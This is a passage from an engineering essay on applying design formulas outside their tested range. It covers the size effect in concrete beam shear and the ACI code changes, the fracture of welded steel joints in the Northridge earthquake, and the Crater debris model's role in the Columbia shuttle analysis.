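G.N.J. Kani's 1967 paper "How Safe Are Our Large Reinforced Concrete Beams?" reported tests on beams from about 6 to 48 inches deep. The shear stress at failure fell considerably as the depth increased. In Japan, Shioya and colleagues reported tests in 1989 on uniformly loaded beams up to about 3 metres (10 feet) deep. The deepest beam failed at roughly a third of the shear stress of the shallowest. Some of the deepest beam's main bars stopped short of the supports, which may have weakened it, so size may not explain the whole difference.

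Collins and Kuchma warned in *How Safe Are Our Large, Lightly Reinforced Concrete Beams, Slabs, and Footings?* (1999) that ACI's procedures could be very unsafe for these members. By then, fracture researchers had generally accepted the size effect for more than a decade, but Bažant and Becq-Giraudon wrote in *Size Effect in Shear Failure of Reinforced Concrete Beams* that design engineers were only starting to accept it, as results from large beams came in. ACI did not change the code for another 20 years.

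### Why size matters

Researchers agree that the stress at failure falls with depth, but they disagree about the reason.

Collins and colleagues explain it by the width of the cracks. A crack in concrete has rough faces, and stones protruding from one face lock against the other and pass shear across the gap. The wider the crack, the less stress this interlock can carry. Their equation for the limit is

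v = 0.18·√f′c / (0.31 + 24w/(a + 16)),

with v and f′c in megapascals (1 MPa is 145 psi), and with the crack width w and the largest stone size a in millimetres. For 43 MPa concrete with 14-millimetre stones, a crack half a millimetre wide can carry about 1.7 MPa, and a crack 3.3 millimetres wide only 0.4 MPa.

Halfway up a beam, the distance between cracks is roughly proportional to the beam's depth. If the steel in two beams stretches by the same percentage, the beam that is twice as deep has cracks about twice as wide at mid-depth, and wider cracks can carry less shear. Johannes Moe suggested this effect of crack width in the published discussion of the committee's 1962 report, but nobody seems to have realized that deeper beams would have wider cracks.

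Zdeněk Bažant of Northwestern University explains the effect by energy. As a crack grows, the concrete beside it relaxes and releases stored elastic energy, while tearing open new crack surface consumes energy. At the same stress, a crack in a beam twice as deep releases about twice as much energy for each inch it advances, but each inch costs the same to open. The deeper beam therefore fails at a lower stress. Bažant's size effect law is

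v = v₀/√(1 + d/d₀),

where v₀ is the stress at failure in a very small beam and d₀ is the depth around which the size effect becomes strong. When d is much larger than d₀, making a beam four times as deep halves the stress at which it fails.

The argument between the two schools continues. *Critique of Critical Shear Crack Theory (CSCT) for fib Model Code Articles* (2018) challenges a European theory that, like the Toronto one, bases shear strength on crack width.

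### The four-metre Toronto strip

In 2015 the Toronto team tested a strip representing a slab 4 metres (13 feet) thick. The strip was 25 centimetres wide, spanned 19 metres and weighed 48 tonnes. The team also cast a strip 30 centimetres deep, with concrete from one of the same trucks, nearly the same percentage of steel and the same ratio of length to depth. This removed most of the differences other than depth that could explain a change in strength.

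The large strip had stirrups on one side of the load and none on the other. After three days of gradual loading, the side without stirrups failed at 685 kilonewtons. The shear stress was 53 psi, compared with 149 psi in the small strip. The old formula gives 158 psi for the large strip's concrete.

The measurements fit the crack-width explanation well. The large strip was 14.5 times as deep as the small one, its widest crack spacing at mid-depth was 12.4 times as large, and its cracks near failure were about 4.5 times as wide. The widths differed less than the spacings because the large strip failed before its steel had stretched as far as the small strip's. At the maximum load, the large strip sagged by about 1/2,000 of its span, too little for anyone in a building to notice.

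Collins and colleagues also compared the strip with earlier beams from the same laboratory. The table gives the measured strength of beams without stirrups divided by the strength each code predicts before safety factors. A value below 1 means the code overestimated the strength, which is unsafe. The last column uses the formula ACI adopted in 2019.

| Effective depth (inches) | ACI 2014 | Canadian code 2014 | ACI 2019 |
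|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 0.97 | 1.19 | 1.4 |
| 36 | 0.68 | 1.06 | 1.3 |
| 55 (two beams) | 0.61 and 0.55 | 1.09 and 0.98 | 1.4 and 1.2 |
| 74 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 1.2 |
| 151 | 0.38 | 1.01 | 1.4 |

The 2014 ACI code was accurate for beams like those in the original data but became steadily less safe as depth increased. The Canadian code, which uses the crack-width theory, stayed close to the measurements throughout.

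The error was even larger for the load that could be added to the strip. The 2014 ACI code predicted failure at 2,615 kilonewtons, 3.8 times the actual load. A slab's own weight uses part of its shear strength, so a code that overestimates the total strength overestimates what is left for other loads by a larger factor. The Canadian code predicted 675 kilonewtons, within 2% of the actual load.

### What engineers predicted

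Before the test, the team invited engineers and academics to predict the result and received 66 entries. In half of them, the predicted failure load was between 1.5 and 5.5 times the actual one.

The University of California, Berkeley, held a similar competition in 2021 for a beam 3.56 metres deep. The winning prediction, from a field of 59 participants, was within 2.7% of the beam's failure load without stirrups. Xu and colleagues called such competitions "in essence, a lottery". The organizers had given the required compressive strength of the concrete but not its tensile strength or fracture energy, which can vary widely between concretes of the same compressive strength. Xu and colleagues simulated the Berkeley beam with three realistic sets of these properties and predicted failure loads of 511, 673 and 884 kilonewtons. They estimated the chance of a prediction as close as the winner's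 at about 0.9%.

This is a good reason not to judge a theory by one accurate prediction, including the Canadian code's prediction for the Toronto strip. But scatter alone is unlikely to explain why so many entries in the Toronto competition were too high. Xu and colleagues estimate that comparable beams usually vary by about 22%, far less than an error of 1.5 to 5.5 times. They also accept that a formula's trend with size should agree with tests on specimens of different sizes made from the same concrete. The old formula's trend was wrong for the Toronto series, which is close to such a test.

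### The de la Concorde overpass

On September 30, 2006, a 20-metre section of the de la Concorde overpass in Laval, near Montreal, fell onto the road below. The collapse killed five people and injured six, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Commission recommends Quebec transport ministry changes way it hires engineering companies* (2007). The section had rested on a thick cantilevered concrete slab without stirrups.

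The experts consulted by the inquiry agreed that this slab had failed in shear. However, they named three other principal causes: the designers had detailed the reinforcing steel badly, the builders had placed it incorrectly, and the concrete was of low quality (Canadian Consulting Engineer, *Commission reports on causes for Laval overpass collapse*). A crack had grown for years in a weak zone under the upper bars. The lack of shear reinforcement was a contributing cause, along with poor waterproofing and damage from repair work in 1992.

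The collapse is therefore weak evidence about the size effect. The slab had split along a deteriorated layer, and even a formula that corrects for depth assumes sound concrete. Stirrups would have crossed that layer and might have held the slab together, even though no strength formula accounted for the damage.

According to Bridgeweb, the inquiry found that neither the standards of the 1970s nor those in force during the inquiry addressed the risk of deteriorated concrete in thick slabs without shear reinforcement. The Commission gave Quebec's transport ministry information about such slabs before the inquiry ended. It later recommended that Canada's highway bridge code require a minimum amount of shear reinforcement in thick slabs.

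### The 2019 size factor

ACI added a size effect in the 2019 edition, ACI 318-19. Northwestern Engineering's *After a 35-Year Push, Bažant's Size Effect Law Adopted for ACI Design* describes the change as the result of a campaign that Bažant began 35 years earlier. Moehle (2019) attributes it to industry concern about thick slabs and deep beams, which were becoming more common in large buildings.

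For ordinary concrete and a member without stirrups or axial load, the formula given in *Development of One-Way Shear Design Provisions of ACI 318-19 for Reinforced Concrete* is

V = 8·λs·ρ^(1/3)·√f′c·b·d,

with the size factor

λs = √(2/(1 + d/10)),

where d is in inches and λs is never more than 1. This is Bažant's law with d₀ set at 10 inches. When the steel ratio ρ is 1.56%, 8·ρ^(1/3) equals 2, so the formula matches the old one for beams up to 10 inches deep. With less steel it gives a lower strength even for shallow beams. The table uses 4,000 psi concrete and a steel ratio of 0.65%, about the same as in the Toronto strip.

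| Effective depth (inches) | Size factor | Old stress limit (psi) | New stress limit (psi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 126 | 94 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 126 | 60 |
| 150 | 0.35 | 126 | 33 |

Doubling a slab's depth from 75 to 150 inches increases the shear force it can carry by 46% under the new formula, compared with 100% under the old one.

The two theories' size factors are closer than the dispute might suggest. For concrete with stones of an inch or more, the crack-width method multiplies the strength by 50/(38 + 0.75d), which is 0.74 when d is 40 inches and 0.33 when d is 150 inches. The method also has a separate term for how far the steel stretches, so the two factors are not exactly equivalent. But given the usual scatter between concretes, a few large tests could hardly show which theory is right.

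The 2019 edition still allows the old formula for members with at least the minimum amount of stirrups, which keep the cracks closer together. In effect, this gave the formula a validity range based on stirrups instead of depth. The evidence for this range is good but not perfect. Five Toronto members with roughly the minimum amount of stirrups reached between 0.73 and 1.04 times the total strength predicted by the 2014 code. At least one of them, the stirrup side of the four-metre strip, had stirrups farther apart than ACI permits.

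### The 2025 edition and what is still disputed

Some manufacturers thought the correction was too severe. Informed Infrastructure's *Code Update* reported that the size factor reduced calculated shear strength by about 30 to 40% and had hurt makers of precast concrete products, such as buried vaults and wastewater tanks.

The current edition, ACI 318-25, relaxes the 2019 rules in two ways. It adds a lower bound to the concrete's calculated shear strength to bring the formula closer to the research data, according to *Code Update* by Taylor and Zeisler, who were the chair and secretary of the code committee. It also restores the 2014 equations for some retaining and basement walls, for shallow foundations that engineers can treat as rigid, and for pile caps (the concrete blocks on top of groups of piles) when the piles are close together. StructurePoint (2026), a software company, explains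 that when piles are close together, the load can arch directly to its supports, which makes the foundation stronger than the general formula predicts.

The exemption for closely spaced piles has a clear physical reason, but a lower bound on calculated strength is harder to justify for very deep slabs. According to StructurePoint, the bound keeps the calculated strength from approaching zero in large, lightly reinforced members, but the old formula overestimated strength most in those same members. The Toronto strip failed at about 0.7·√f′c, or 53 psi. A lower bound of √f′c, half the old value, would put its strength at 79 psi before safety factors, about 50% more than it carried.

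Researchers also disagree about how conservative the 2019 formula is at great depth. Girotto and colleagues simulated beams 1 to 4 metres deep, after checking their computer model against six real tests. The simulated strength averaged 1.26 times the 2019 prediction for the shallowest beams and 1.71 times for the deepest, which suggests that the size factor falls too quickly with depth. The Toronto tests do not show this trend. Their ratio of measured to predicted strength is about 1.3 at a depth of 36 inches and 1.4 at 151 inches, although only one of those beams was more than 2 metres deep. The 2023 edition of the European concrete code predicted the simulated strengths more closely, with an average ratio of 1.07.

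## Welded steel frames in the 1994 Northridge earthquake

Like the concrete shear formula, the code rule for welded joints in California's steel frames had no limit on beam depth. Laboratories had tested these joints on beams up to 24 inches deep. When the Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles on January 17, 1994, many of the joints that cracked were on beams 30 or 36 inches deep. None of the frames collapsed and nobody died in these buildings, but steel fractured where engineers had expected it to bend.

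### What a moment connection does

An earthquake pushes a building sideways, and the rectangles formed by its beams and columns tend to lean into parallelograms. Diagonal braces or solid walls can prevent this, but they get in the way of windows and open floors. A moment connection instead holds the end of a beam at a right angle to the column, so the frame can lean only if its beams and columns bend. ("Moment" is the engineering term for a bending effect, measured as force times distance.)

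The beams have an I-shaped cross-section, with a flange at the top and bottom and a vertical web between them. Bending stretches one flange and squeezes the other. In the standard California joint, welds attached both flanges directly to the column, and bolts attached the web to a small plate on the column.

Designers expected the ends of the beams to yield, or bend permanently without breaking, in a severe earthquake. Yielding absorbs energy, so codes allowed much weaker frames than the full earthquake force would require. The 1988 Uniform Building Code, the model code used in the western United States, divided the calculated force by 12 for this kind of frame. Real frames were often stronger than the minimum. Reis and Bonowitz, in *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*, describe two that had 3.5 to 4 times the required strength, which is still only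 about a third of the full calculated force.

Engineers measure this bending as plastic rotation, the angle by which the end of the beam permanently turns. They believed the standard joint could reach 0.015 to 0.02 radians, or about one degree. In a storey 13 feet high, a rotation of 0.02 radians lets one floor shift about 3 inches relative to the next.

### The Berkeley tests and the building code

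Between 1965 and 1972, Egor Popov and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published tests of fewer than 40 joints, most of which they bent back and forth until something failed. In 28 of the joints, the beam was only 8 inches deep and weighed 20 pounds per foot. The largest series, 24 joints reported in 1969, reached plastic rotations of 0.046 to 0.069. Popov and Pinkney warned engineers in their report to extrapolate to other beam sizes only with caution.

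Popov and Stephen followed in 1972 with tests of beams 18 and 24 inches deep, the heaviest weighing 76 pounds per foot. They ran seven or eight tests (Reis and Bonowitz give both numbers). The joints reached rotations of 0.02 to 0.06, but four of the five with bolted webs broke abruptly. The researchers still praised the joint's overall ductility, its ability to deform without breaking. According to Hamburger, in *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames*, the bolted-web joint then became standard in the western United States. It cost about half as much as a joint with bolted flange plates.

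The 1970 Uniform Building Code required each joint to be strong enough for the beam to reach its full bending strength. The 1988 edition named a joint that designers could assume was adequate. In this joint, the flanges needed full-thickness welds to the column, and the web connection had to carry the vertical load. Some beams also needed extra web welds. Any other type of joint had to be strong enough for 125% of the beam's bending strength.

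The rule limited how thin a flange could be for its width, but it set no maximum beam depth, weight or flange thickness, and no minimum span-to-depth ratio.

Steel frames had a good reputation from earlier earthquakes, but it was based mostly on a different kind of building. The frames that survived the 1906 San Francisco earthquake had riveted joints and masonry walls that helped hold them up. After the large earthquakes of 1964, 1971 and 1985, engineers closely inspected fewer than a dozen modern welded frames in total.

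### How practice changed

In early welded frames, nearly every joint helped resist sideways forces, so the beams could be small. As labour became more expensive, designers saved money by using fewer moment connections and larger beams. By the 1980s some buildings relied on a few frames around the perimeter, each only one or two bays wide.

The amount a beam's flange must stretch depends on both its depth and its span. In an earthquake, the bending moment is greatest at the column and falls to roughly zero at midspan. Suppose the beam yields wherever the moment is at least 90% of its peak. With 30 feet between the columns, the yielded part at each end is then 18 inches long, however deep the beam is. The average strain in the flange over that length is

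strain = θ·d/(2·Lp),

where θ is the plastic rotation, d the beam's depth and Lp the yielded length. At a rotation of 0.02, the flange of an 18-inch beam stretches by 1% and that of a 36-inch beam by 2%. Thick flanges make matters worse, because the surrounding steel restrains the middle of the joint and makes it harder for the metal there to yield.

Erectors also replaced hand-held welding rods with a continuous wire fed by a machine, which was much faster. The most common wire, E70T-4, had no guaranteed notch toughness, the ability to stop a crack from spreading out of a flaw. Meanwhile, steel mills had begun to use more scrap, and steel sold with a minimum yield strength of 36,000 pounds per square inch often yielded at about 50,000. A beam that strong pulls on its welds with nearly 40% more force before it yields than one that just meets the minimum.

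| Change in practice | Tested before 1994? | Limited by the 1988 rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Beams 30 to 36 inches deep | No | No |
| Wire without guaranteed toughness | Yes, from 1972, with abrupt fractures | No |
| Steel stronger than specified | Not systematically | No |
| Fewer joints sharing the force | Hardly, since most tests used single joints | No |

Only the beam sizes were clearly outside the tested range. For the welding wire, the Berkeley team had data and the data were worrying.

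### Warnings before 1994

Daniels and Collin cautioned against untested beam sizes in 1972, the year of the second Berkeley series. The results of later tests, still on beams no deeper than 24 inches, were more direct warnings. The table includes only joints that represented ordinary practice or a proposed design.

| Year | Joints | Beam depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 8 | 18 in | Three exceeded a plastic rotation of 0.02 |
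| 1988 | 8 | 18 and 21 in | Four exceeded 0.01 |
| 1991 | 7 | 16 in | All failed below 0.03, including elastic rotation |
| 1993 | 8 | 21 and 24 in | One reached 0.015 |

The 1985 tests used half-size models for a 47-storey building in San Francisco that was to have 36-inch beams. Six of the eight models failed in a brittle way, but the researchers concluded that they had verified the design.

Researchers usually blamed early fractures on bad welding. They were often right, but the results were still relevant because welders on building sites made the same mistakes. In 1993, a month before the earthquake, Engelhardt and Husain published the last results in the table and called for a careful review of the joint. A welding expert had already objected to their suggestion that the flaws in their specimens were typical, calling it "very much out of line". Popov later regretted not having been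 "sufficiently loudmouthed about how bad they were".

Earlier earthquakes had also left evidence, but ceilings and fireproofing hid it. A six-storey building on San Francisco Bay was nearly complete when the Loma Prieta earthquake struck in 1989. Inspectors did not examine its frame until 1996, when they found 107 damaged connections.

### What the earthquake broke

Some of the first damage in 1994 was discovered by accident. Hamburger describes an engineer who opened a ceiling in Santa Clarita's city hall and was surprised when a broken bolt fell out. Many damaged buildings were not leaning and had no obvious cracks in their walls.

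The fractures usually began at the weld between the beam's bottom flange and the column. Some ran through the weld, while others tore a piece out of the column's flange or continued into its web. Some joints broke while the rest of the building was still essentially elastic, so the yielding that was supposed to protect the frame had barely started.

Early damage counts were unreliable. Inspectors used ultrasound to look for hidden cracks, found many small flaws at the base of the welds, and counted them as earthquake damage. Most experts now think the flaws dated from construction. Reis and Bonowitz estimate that such flaws made up about two thirds of the damage first reported.

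Leaving them out, Reis and Bonowitz counted 155 buildings with enough inspected connections to judge. Of these, 65 had no damaged connections, 66 had damage in up to a fifth of the connections inspected, and 24 had more. The worst was the four-storey headquarters of the mining company U.S. Borax, where 75% of the connections were damaged. Hamburger gives a lower figure of more than 20 buildings with visible fractures, perhaps because that paper describes the early inspections. The larger count is better evidence for the whole region, although it includes few buildings above 20 storeys because Los Angeles did not require inspections downtown.

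These records are less useful for finding the cause, because they show no strong link between damage and building height, and Reis and Bonowitz did not break them down by beam size. The evidence about beam depth therefore comes mainly from laboratories.

### Dividing the blame

In 1994 Engelhardt and Sabol tested full-size joints that matched the conditions in which some of the first fractures had appeared. California's structural engineers' association and two research organizations then formed the SAC Joint Venture to investigate. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) provided most of the programme's $12 million. In 1995 SAC tested full-scale joints built the old way, along with possible repairs. Researchers at Cornell used computer models to reproduce the fractures from both the buildings and these tests, and identified the weld as the critical point because it combined flaws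 with low toughness.

SAC did not assign each factor a percentage of the blame, but experiments that changed one factor at a time give some idea of which ones mattered. Tougher weld metal significantly improved the old joint, but replacing the welding wire alone would not have been enough. Roeder, in *Performance of Moment-Resisting Connections*, reports that in University of Michigan tests, joints with tougher metal still fell short of the required ductility at the beam sizes then in common use.

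Beam depth had a separate effect. Roeder and Foutch compared 91 earlier tests and found that deeper beams could bend less before they broke, though the results were widely scattered. Later tests confirmed the trend, and Roeder found it in every type of steel moment connection. In bolted end-plate joints, for instance, deep beams reached less plastic rotation even though the joint was quite different.

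The details of the joint also made cracks more likely. Welders often sat on top of the beam to weld the bottom flange and had to stop at the web, which left flaws in the middle of the joint. A steel backing bar under the weld hid many of these flaws from inspectors. Holes cut in the web to give the welder access concentrated strain in the flange and could start a crack even when the weld was sound. Researchers at Lehigh University found that welding the whole web to the column made the joint more ductile than bolting it.

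The owners of one Santa Monica building sued several parties and received settlements of $6 million from Lincoln Electric, which made the welding wire, and $5.5 million from the other defendants, who included the contractor, the inspector and the structural engineer. Because the claims were settled, no court decided what had caused the fractures.

### Approval within limits

In September 1994, an emergency change to the Uniform Building Code removed the standard joint. Designers had to justify their connections with tests that bent full joints back and forth. These tests were slow and expensive, and a failed test could end a project.

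The lasting remedy was prequalification, in which a committee reviews the tests of a connection and publishes the limits within which designers can use it without testing it again. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) issued its first standard of this kind in 2005. That edition covered two connections and the 2016 edition covered nine, according to ENR's *AISC Standard Update Includes Nine Prequalified Steel Moment Connections*. The current edition covers eleven.

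Outside the limits, a designer needs new tests. AISC's separate seismic provisions require a special moment frame, the most ductile class, to have joints that survive a sideways drift of 0.04 radians and keep at least 80% of the beam's bending strength. The test beam must be at least 90% as deep as the real one and weigh at least 75% as much per foot. This rule still allows limited extrapolation. Under it, the 1972 test beams, which were 24 inches deep and weighed 76 pounds per foot, could have supported designs with beams up to about 27 inches deep and 101 pounds per foot.

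A few successful tests are weak evidence of reliability, as Reis and Bonowitz point out. If one joint in four would break too early, two tests would both succeed 56% of the time, and three would all succeed 42% of the time. The Wilks method used for reactor fuel needs 59 results to support its 95% claim.

### The reduced beam section

One of the most common prequalified connections uses a weakened beam. The fabricator cuts a shallow curve out of both edges of each flange, a short distance from the column, so that the beam yields at the cut instead of at the weld.

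The beam's bending strength is proportional to its plastic section modulus Z. At the middle of the cut this falls to

Z_cut = Z − 2·c·t·(d − t),

where c is the depth of the cut on each side, t the flange thickness and d the beam's depth. Take a beam 35.9 inches deep that weighs 150 pounds per foot, with a flange 12 inches wide and 0.94 inches thick and a Z of 581 cubic inches. The deepest cut allowed is a quarter of the flange's width, or 3 inches. It reduces Z to 384, about 66% of the original.

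Steel gets stronger as it stretches, and AISC's method accounts for a peak strength 15% above the expected yield strength in this case. An uncut beam could therefore load the weld to 115% of the beam's expected plastic strength. With the cut, the peak moment at the cut is 76% of that strength. The moment rises towards the column. For a 30-foot clear span with the cut centred 20.5 inches from the column, it reaches about 86% at the weld, ignoring the weight of the floor. AISC limits it to 100% there.

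The table compares the original limits in FEMA's *Recommended Seismic Design Criteria for New Steel Moment-Frame Buildings* (2000) with those in AISC's *Prequalified Connections for Special and Intermediate Steel Moment Frames for Seismic Applications* (2022). Depths are nominal, and the limits are for special moment frames.

| Limit | FEMA, 2000 | AISC, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest beam depth | 36 in | 44 in |
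| Greatest beam weight | 300 lb/ft | 408 lb/ft |
| Greatest flange thickness | 1¾ in | 2⅛ in |
| Smallest ratio of clear span to depth | 7 | 7 |
| Column depth | 12 or 14 in | Up to 40 in for rolled shapes |

The original limits closely followed the tests. Many laboratories had copied the member sizes in Engelhardt and Sabol's experiments, so much of the early data came from heavy 36-inch beams. The weight limit matched the heaviest beam tested with this connection, which weighed 300 pounds per foot, and the flange limit was about 4% above that beam's flange thickness of 1.68 inches. The span-to-depth limit excludes short, deep beams, whose flanges stretch more at the same rotation.

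To extend a limit, a panel of engineers and researchers reviews new test results and supporting analysis, then decides on a revision by consensus. The test-size rule requires tests on beams about 40 inches deep and weighing at least 306 pounds per foot to justify using a 44-inch-deep beam that weighs 408 pounds per foot. Engelhardt, who had published the warning a month before the earthquake, chaired the panel for the 2022 edition.

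The panel relaxed the size limits but left some other requirements unchanged. A beam usually needs extra sideways bracing near the cut, but AISC waives this if the beam is well attached to a concrete floor. The largest sizes this exemption covers are still 36-inch beams weighing 302 pounds per foot and 36-inch columns.

For some connections, readers can easily compare the standard's limits with the test data. Its commentary on ConXL, a patented joint with a bolted steel collar, lists the beam size and the rotation reached in each test. The tested beams were 18 to 30 inches deep, the same as the permitted range. However, none of the specimens had a concrete floor slab, and the panel relied on tests of another connection to judge how a slab would affect the joint. For bolted end plates, AISC publishes the largest and smallest tested values of each main dimension. Some combinations of dimensions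 within these limits may be untested, as in the reactor fuel example.

The next edition of the prequalified connections standard is due in 2027. Modern Steel Construction's *Next Edition Prequalified Connections Standard Available for Comment* (2024) reports that AISC opened the draft to public comment for six weeks and that the draft widens the limits for two more connections.

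## The Crater formula and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia

Crater, a formula for debris damage to the space shuttle, had stated limits, unlike the code rules for concrete shear and welded steel joints, which set no limit on beam depth. The engineers who used Crater in January 2003 knew the debris was far larger than anything in the tests behind the formula, but they still relied on how the formula had performed in them.

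Columbia lifted off on January 16. About 82 seconds later, a large piece of insulating foam broke away from the fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle returned on February 1, superheated air entered through a hole in the front edge of that wing and melted the aluminium structure inside. The shuttle broke apart, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) covers the physical cause and the analysis engineers did while Columbia was in orbit.

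Light, fragile tiles protected the underside of the wing from heat, and panels of a brittle composite called reinforced carbon-carbon protected the front edge. Engineers had a separate damage formula for each material, and Crater was the one for tiles.

### The formula and its limits

Crater began in 1966 as an equation for the pits that tiny meteoroids make in spacecraft. Between 1979 and 1985, engineers modified it for shuttle tiles. It reads

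p = K·d·(L/d)^0.45·(V − V\*)^(2/3).

Here p is the depth of the hole, and L and d are the length and diameter of the debris. V is the part of the debris's velocity that points straight into the tile, and V\* is the value of V needed to break the tile's hard coating. The factor K depends on the two materials:

K = 0.0195·ρp^0.27 / (ρt^(1/6)·St^(1/4)),

where ρp is the density of the debris, ρt is the density of the tile and St is the tile's compressive strength. The constant 0.0195 is empirical, and it works only with inches, pounds and seconds. For debris of a given shape and speed, the depth is proportional to d apart from any change in V\*, so the formula assumes that a piece three times as large in every direction makes a hole about three times as deep.

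The tests behind Crater used ice in 1978 and foam in 1979 and 1999. No projectile was larger than 3 cubic inches, and the targets were single tiles instead of the tiled surface of a real shuttle. The table compares the limits that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board lists for the formula with the values for Columbia.

| Input | Stated limit | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
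| Debris density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |

Only the diameter was outside its limit, but this put the calculation far outside the test data. A block measuring 20 by 10 by 6 inches has a volume of 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that of the largest piece tested. Some of the calculations assumed a block of 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the volume of that test piece.

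The stated limits allowed larger pieces of foam than any tested. A foam rod 2 inches thick and 40 inches long meets the limits on diameter and proportions, but its volume is about 126 cubic inches, or 42 times the largest volume tested.

Engineers had not tested larger debris because they did not believe it could hit the shuttle. But in 1983 a fuel tank lost a piece of foam measuring 19 by 12 inches, and in 1992 another lost a piece measuring 26 by 10 inches. After the 1992 flight, inspectors found a gouge 9 inches long, the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. Despite this evidence, the 1999 tests used only small pieces.

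### The prediction for Columbia

Boeing engineers worked through a holiday weekend to estimate the foam's size, speed and angle from launch video, and their estimates later proved accurate. The engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used the program only twice before, and had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. Crater was essentially a spreadsheet, according to FlightGlobal. It calculated a penetration depth for the oversized foam, whereas some reactor programs would have reported an error and stopped.

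*Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003) presents Boeing's results in slides dated January 23. At one possible point of impact, the foam would have hit the tile at 720 feet per second and an angle of 13 degrees, so its speed perpendicular to the surface would have been 720 × sin 13°, or 162 feet per second (1,944 inches per second). The foam was 20 inches long and 6 inches thick, with a density of 0.0014 pounds per cubic inch. The tile had a density of 0.0052 pounds per cubic inch and a strength of 53 pounds per square inch. With V\* set to zero, the formula gives a penetration depth of 4.7 inches, the same as on the slides. The tile at that point was 2.6 to 2.8 inches thick.

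The slides gave results for the lightest type of tile at five locations, and at each one the predicted hole was deeper than the tile. Damage that deep would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry.

The engineers expected less damage than Crater predicted because the formula had overestimated the depth of holes in tests with small debris and ignored the lowest layer of each tile, which is denser and much stronger than the rest. They concluded that this layer would survive. According to the slides, Columbia could return safely even with significant tile damage, as long as an unfinished heating calculation for several missing tiles gave an acceptable result.

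The title of one slide described the test data as showing conservatism, but the same slide stated that the "flight condition is significantly outside of test database" and gave a volume of 1,920 cubic inches for the flight condition, compared with 3 in the tests. The engineers had checked the range and reported that the flight condition was outside it, but this did not change their conclusion.

### Why small tests could not show that Crater was conservative for large foam

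In one of the small tests, a one-inch cube of foam hit a tile at 800 feet per second and an angle of 30 degrees and left a crater a quarter of an inch deep, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003), an analysis by Southwest Research Institute. With V\* at zero, Crater predicts 0.84 inches, more than three times the measured depth. If the same ratio had applied to Columbia, the predicted 4.7-inch hole would have been 1.4 inches deep, well within the thickness of the tile.

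Crater's overprediction came partly from the tile's coating, which small pieces of foam often failed to break. Boeing expected the coating's effect to depend on the size of the debris. The main depths on Boeing's slides match the formula with V\* set to zero, as if the coating offered no resistance. Parker and colleagues also listed the speed perpendicular to the surface needed to break the coating.

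| Volume of foam (cubic inches) | Speed needed (feet per second) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 542 | Test |
| 0.33 | 375 | Test |
| 1 | 267 | Test |
| 3 | 208 | Test |
| 1,920 | 33 | Estimate for Columbia |

The last value is roughly what a power law fitted to the other four would give. By these figures, the coating should stop a 3-cubic-inch piece moving into the tile at 162 feet per second, but with V\* set to zero the formula predicts that a piece measuring 1 by 1 by 3 inches would make a hole about three quarters of an inch deep. For the large piece, including the estimated V\* of 33 feet per second lowers the predicted depth only from 4.7 inches to 4.1. On Boeing's figures, setting V\* to zero made the formula very conservative for small debris but would have made little difference for the foam that hit Columbia.

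A formula's conservatism inside a range is therefore not evidence that it is conservative outside it, because its errors can shrink or change sign when conditions change. For example, the straight line fitted to y = x² earlier is slightly too high at x = 2 and far too low at x = 6.

The small tests also could not show whether the dense lower layer would stop a large piece of foam, because a crater a quarter of an inch deep does not reach that layer.

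Boeing had one large strike for comparison, from the 1992 flight. The formula predicted a gouge 0.53 inches deep, and the actual depth was 0.5 inches, so the prediction did not appear conservative. But the engineers had to estimate the impact angle, and raising it from 3.2 to 5.2 degrees triples the predicted depth to 1.6 inches. The match is therefore weak evidence for or against the formula's conservatism.

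Research after the accident found that large foam was less dangerous to tile than Boeing's extrapolated speed suggested. Southwest Research Institute calculated that foam begins to crush tile at about 224 feet per second, measured perpendicular to the surface, for any piece wide enough to load the tile fully. Very small pieces probably buckle first, so they need a higher speed. The speed needed therefore falls with size at first, then levels off instead of dropping to Boeing's 33 feet per second.

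Investigators also fired foam at a tiled landing gear door five times, at 717 to 827 feet per second and angles of 5 to 13 degrees. Two shots did no damage and three left small gouges at the edges of tiles. For the shot at 13 degrees, Crater predicts a hole about 5 inches deep if the foam is the size Boeing assumed, so it was still conservative for tile in these conditions. The engineers were probably right that the foam would not have destroyed the tiles, but they did not have this evidence in January.

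Some doubt remains because the foam was spinning, and Crater has no term for spin. At an early estimate of 30 turns per second, the end of a 19-inch piece moves at about 150 feet per second. In the Columbia Accident Investigation Board analysis, that speed was enough to make an otherwise harmless strike at 8 degrees damaging if the foam landed in the wrong orientation. A later estimate of 18 turns per second gives about 90 feet per second, which would not have been enough in the same example.

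### The ice-based formula for the leading edge

The foam hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing. The formula for these panels resembled Crater, but its test data came from ice impacts. In 1984, engineers had fired cylinders of ice, 0.875 inches in diameter and 3.75 inches long, at the carbon material to find out how thick a panel had to be to withstand ice. They then considered ice the only realistic threat. Parker and colleagues noted that they had no test data for foam hitting the panels.

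The Crater formula was applied to a piece of debris measuring 20 by 10 by 6 inches and moving at 720 feet per second. A typical panel was 0.233 inches thick.

| Angle of impact | Predicted depth (inches) |
|---|---|
| 5° | 0.11 |
| 10° | 0.18 |
| 15° | 0.23 |
| 20° | 0.28 |
| 25° | 0.33 |

The formula therefore predicted that the debris would go through the panel at angles above about 15 degrees. In a separate analysis, one of the foam's possible paths hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that this would not be a problem because foam is lighter and softer than ice, but they did not calculate how much difference this would make. Some team members were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

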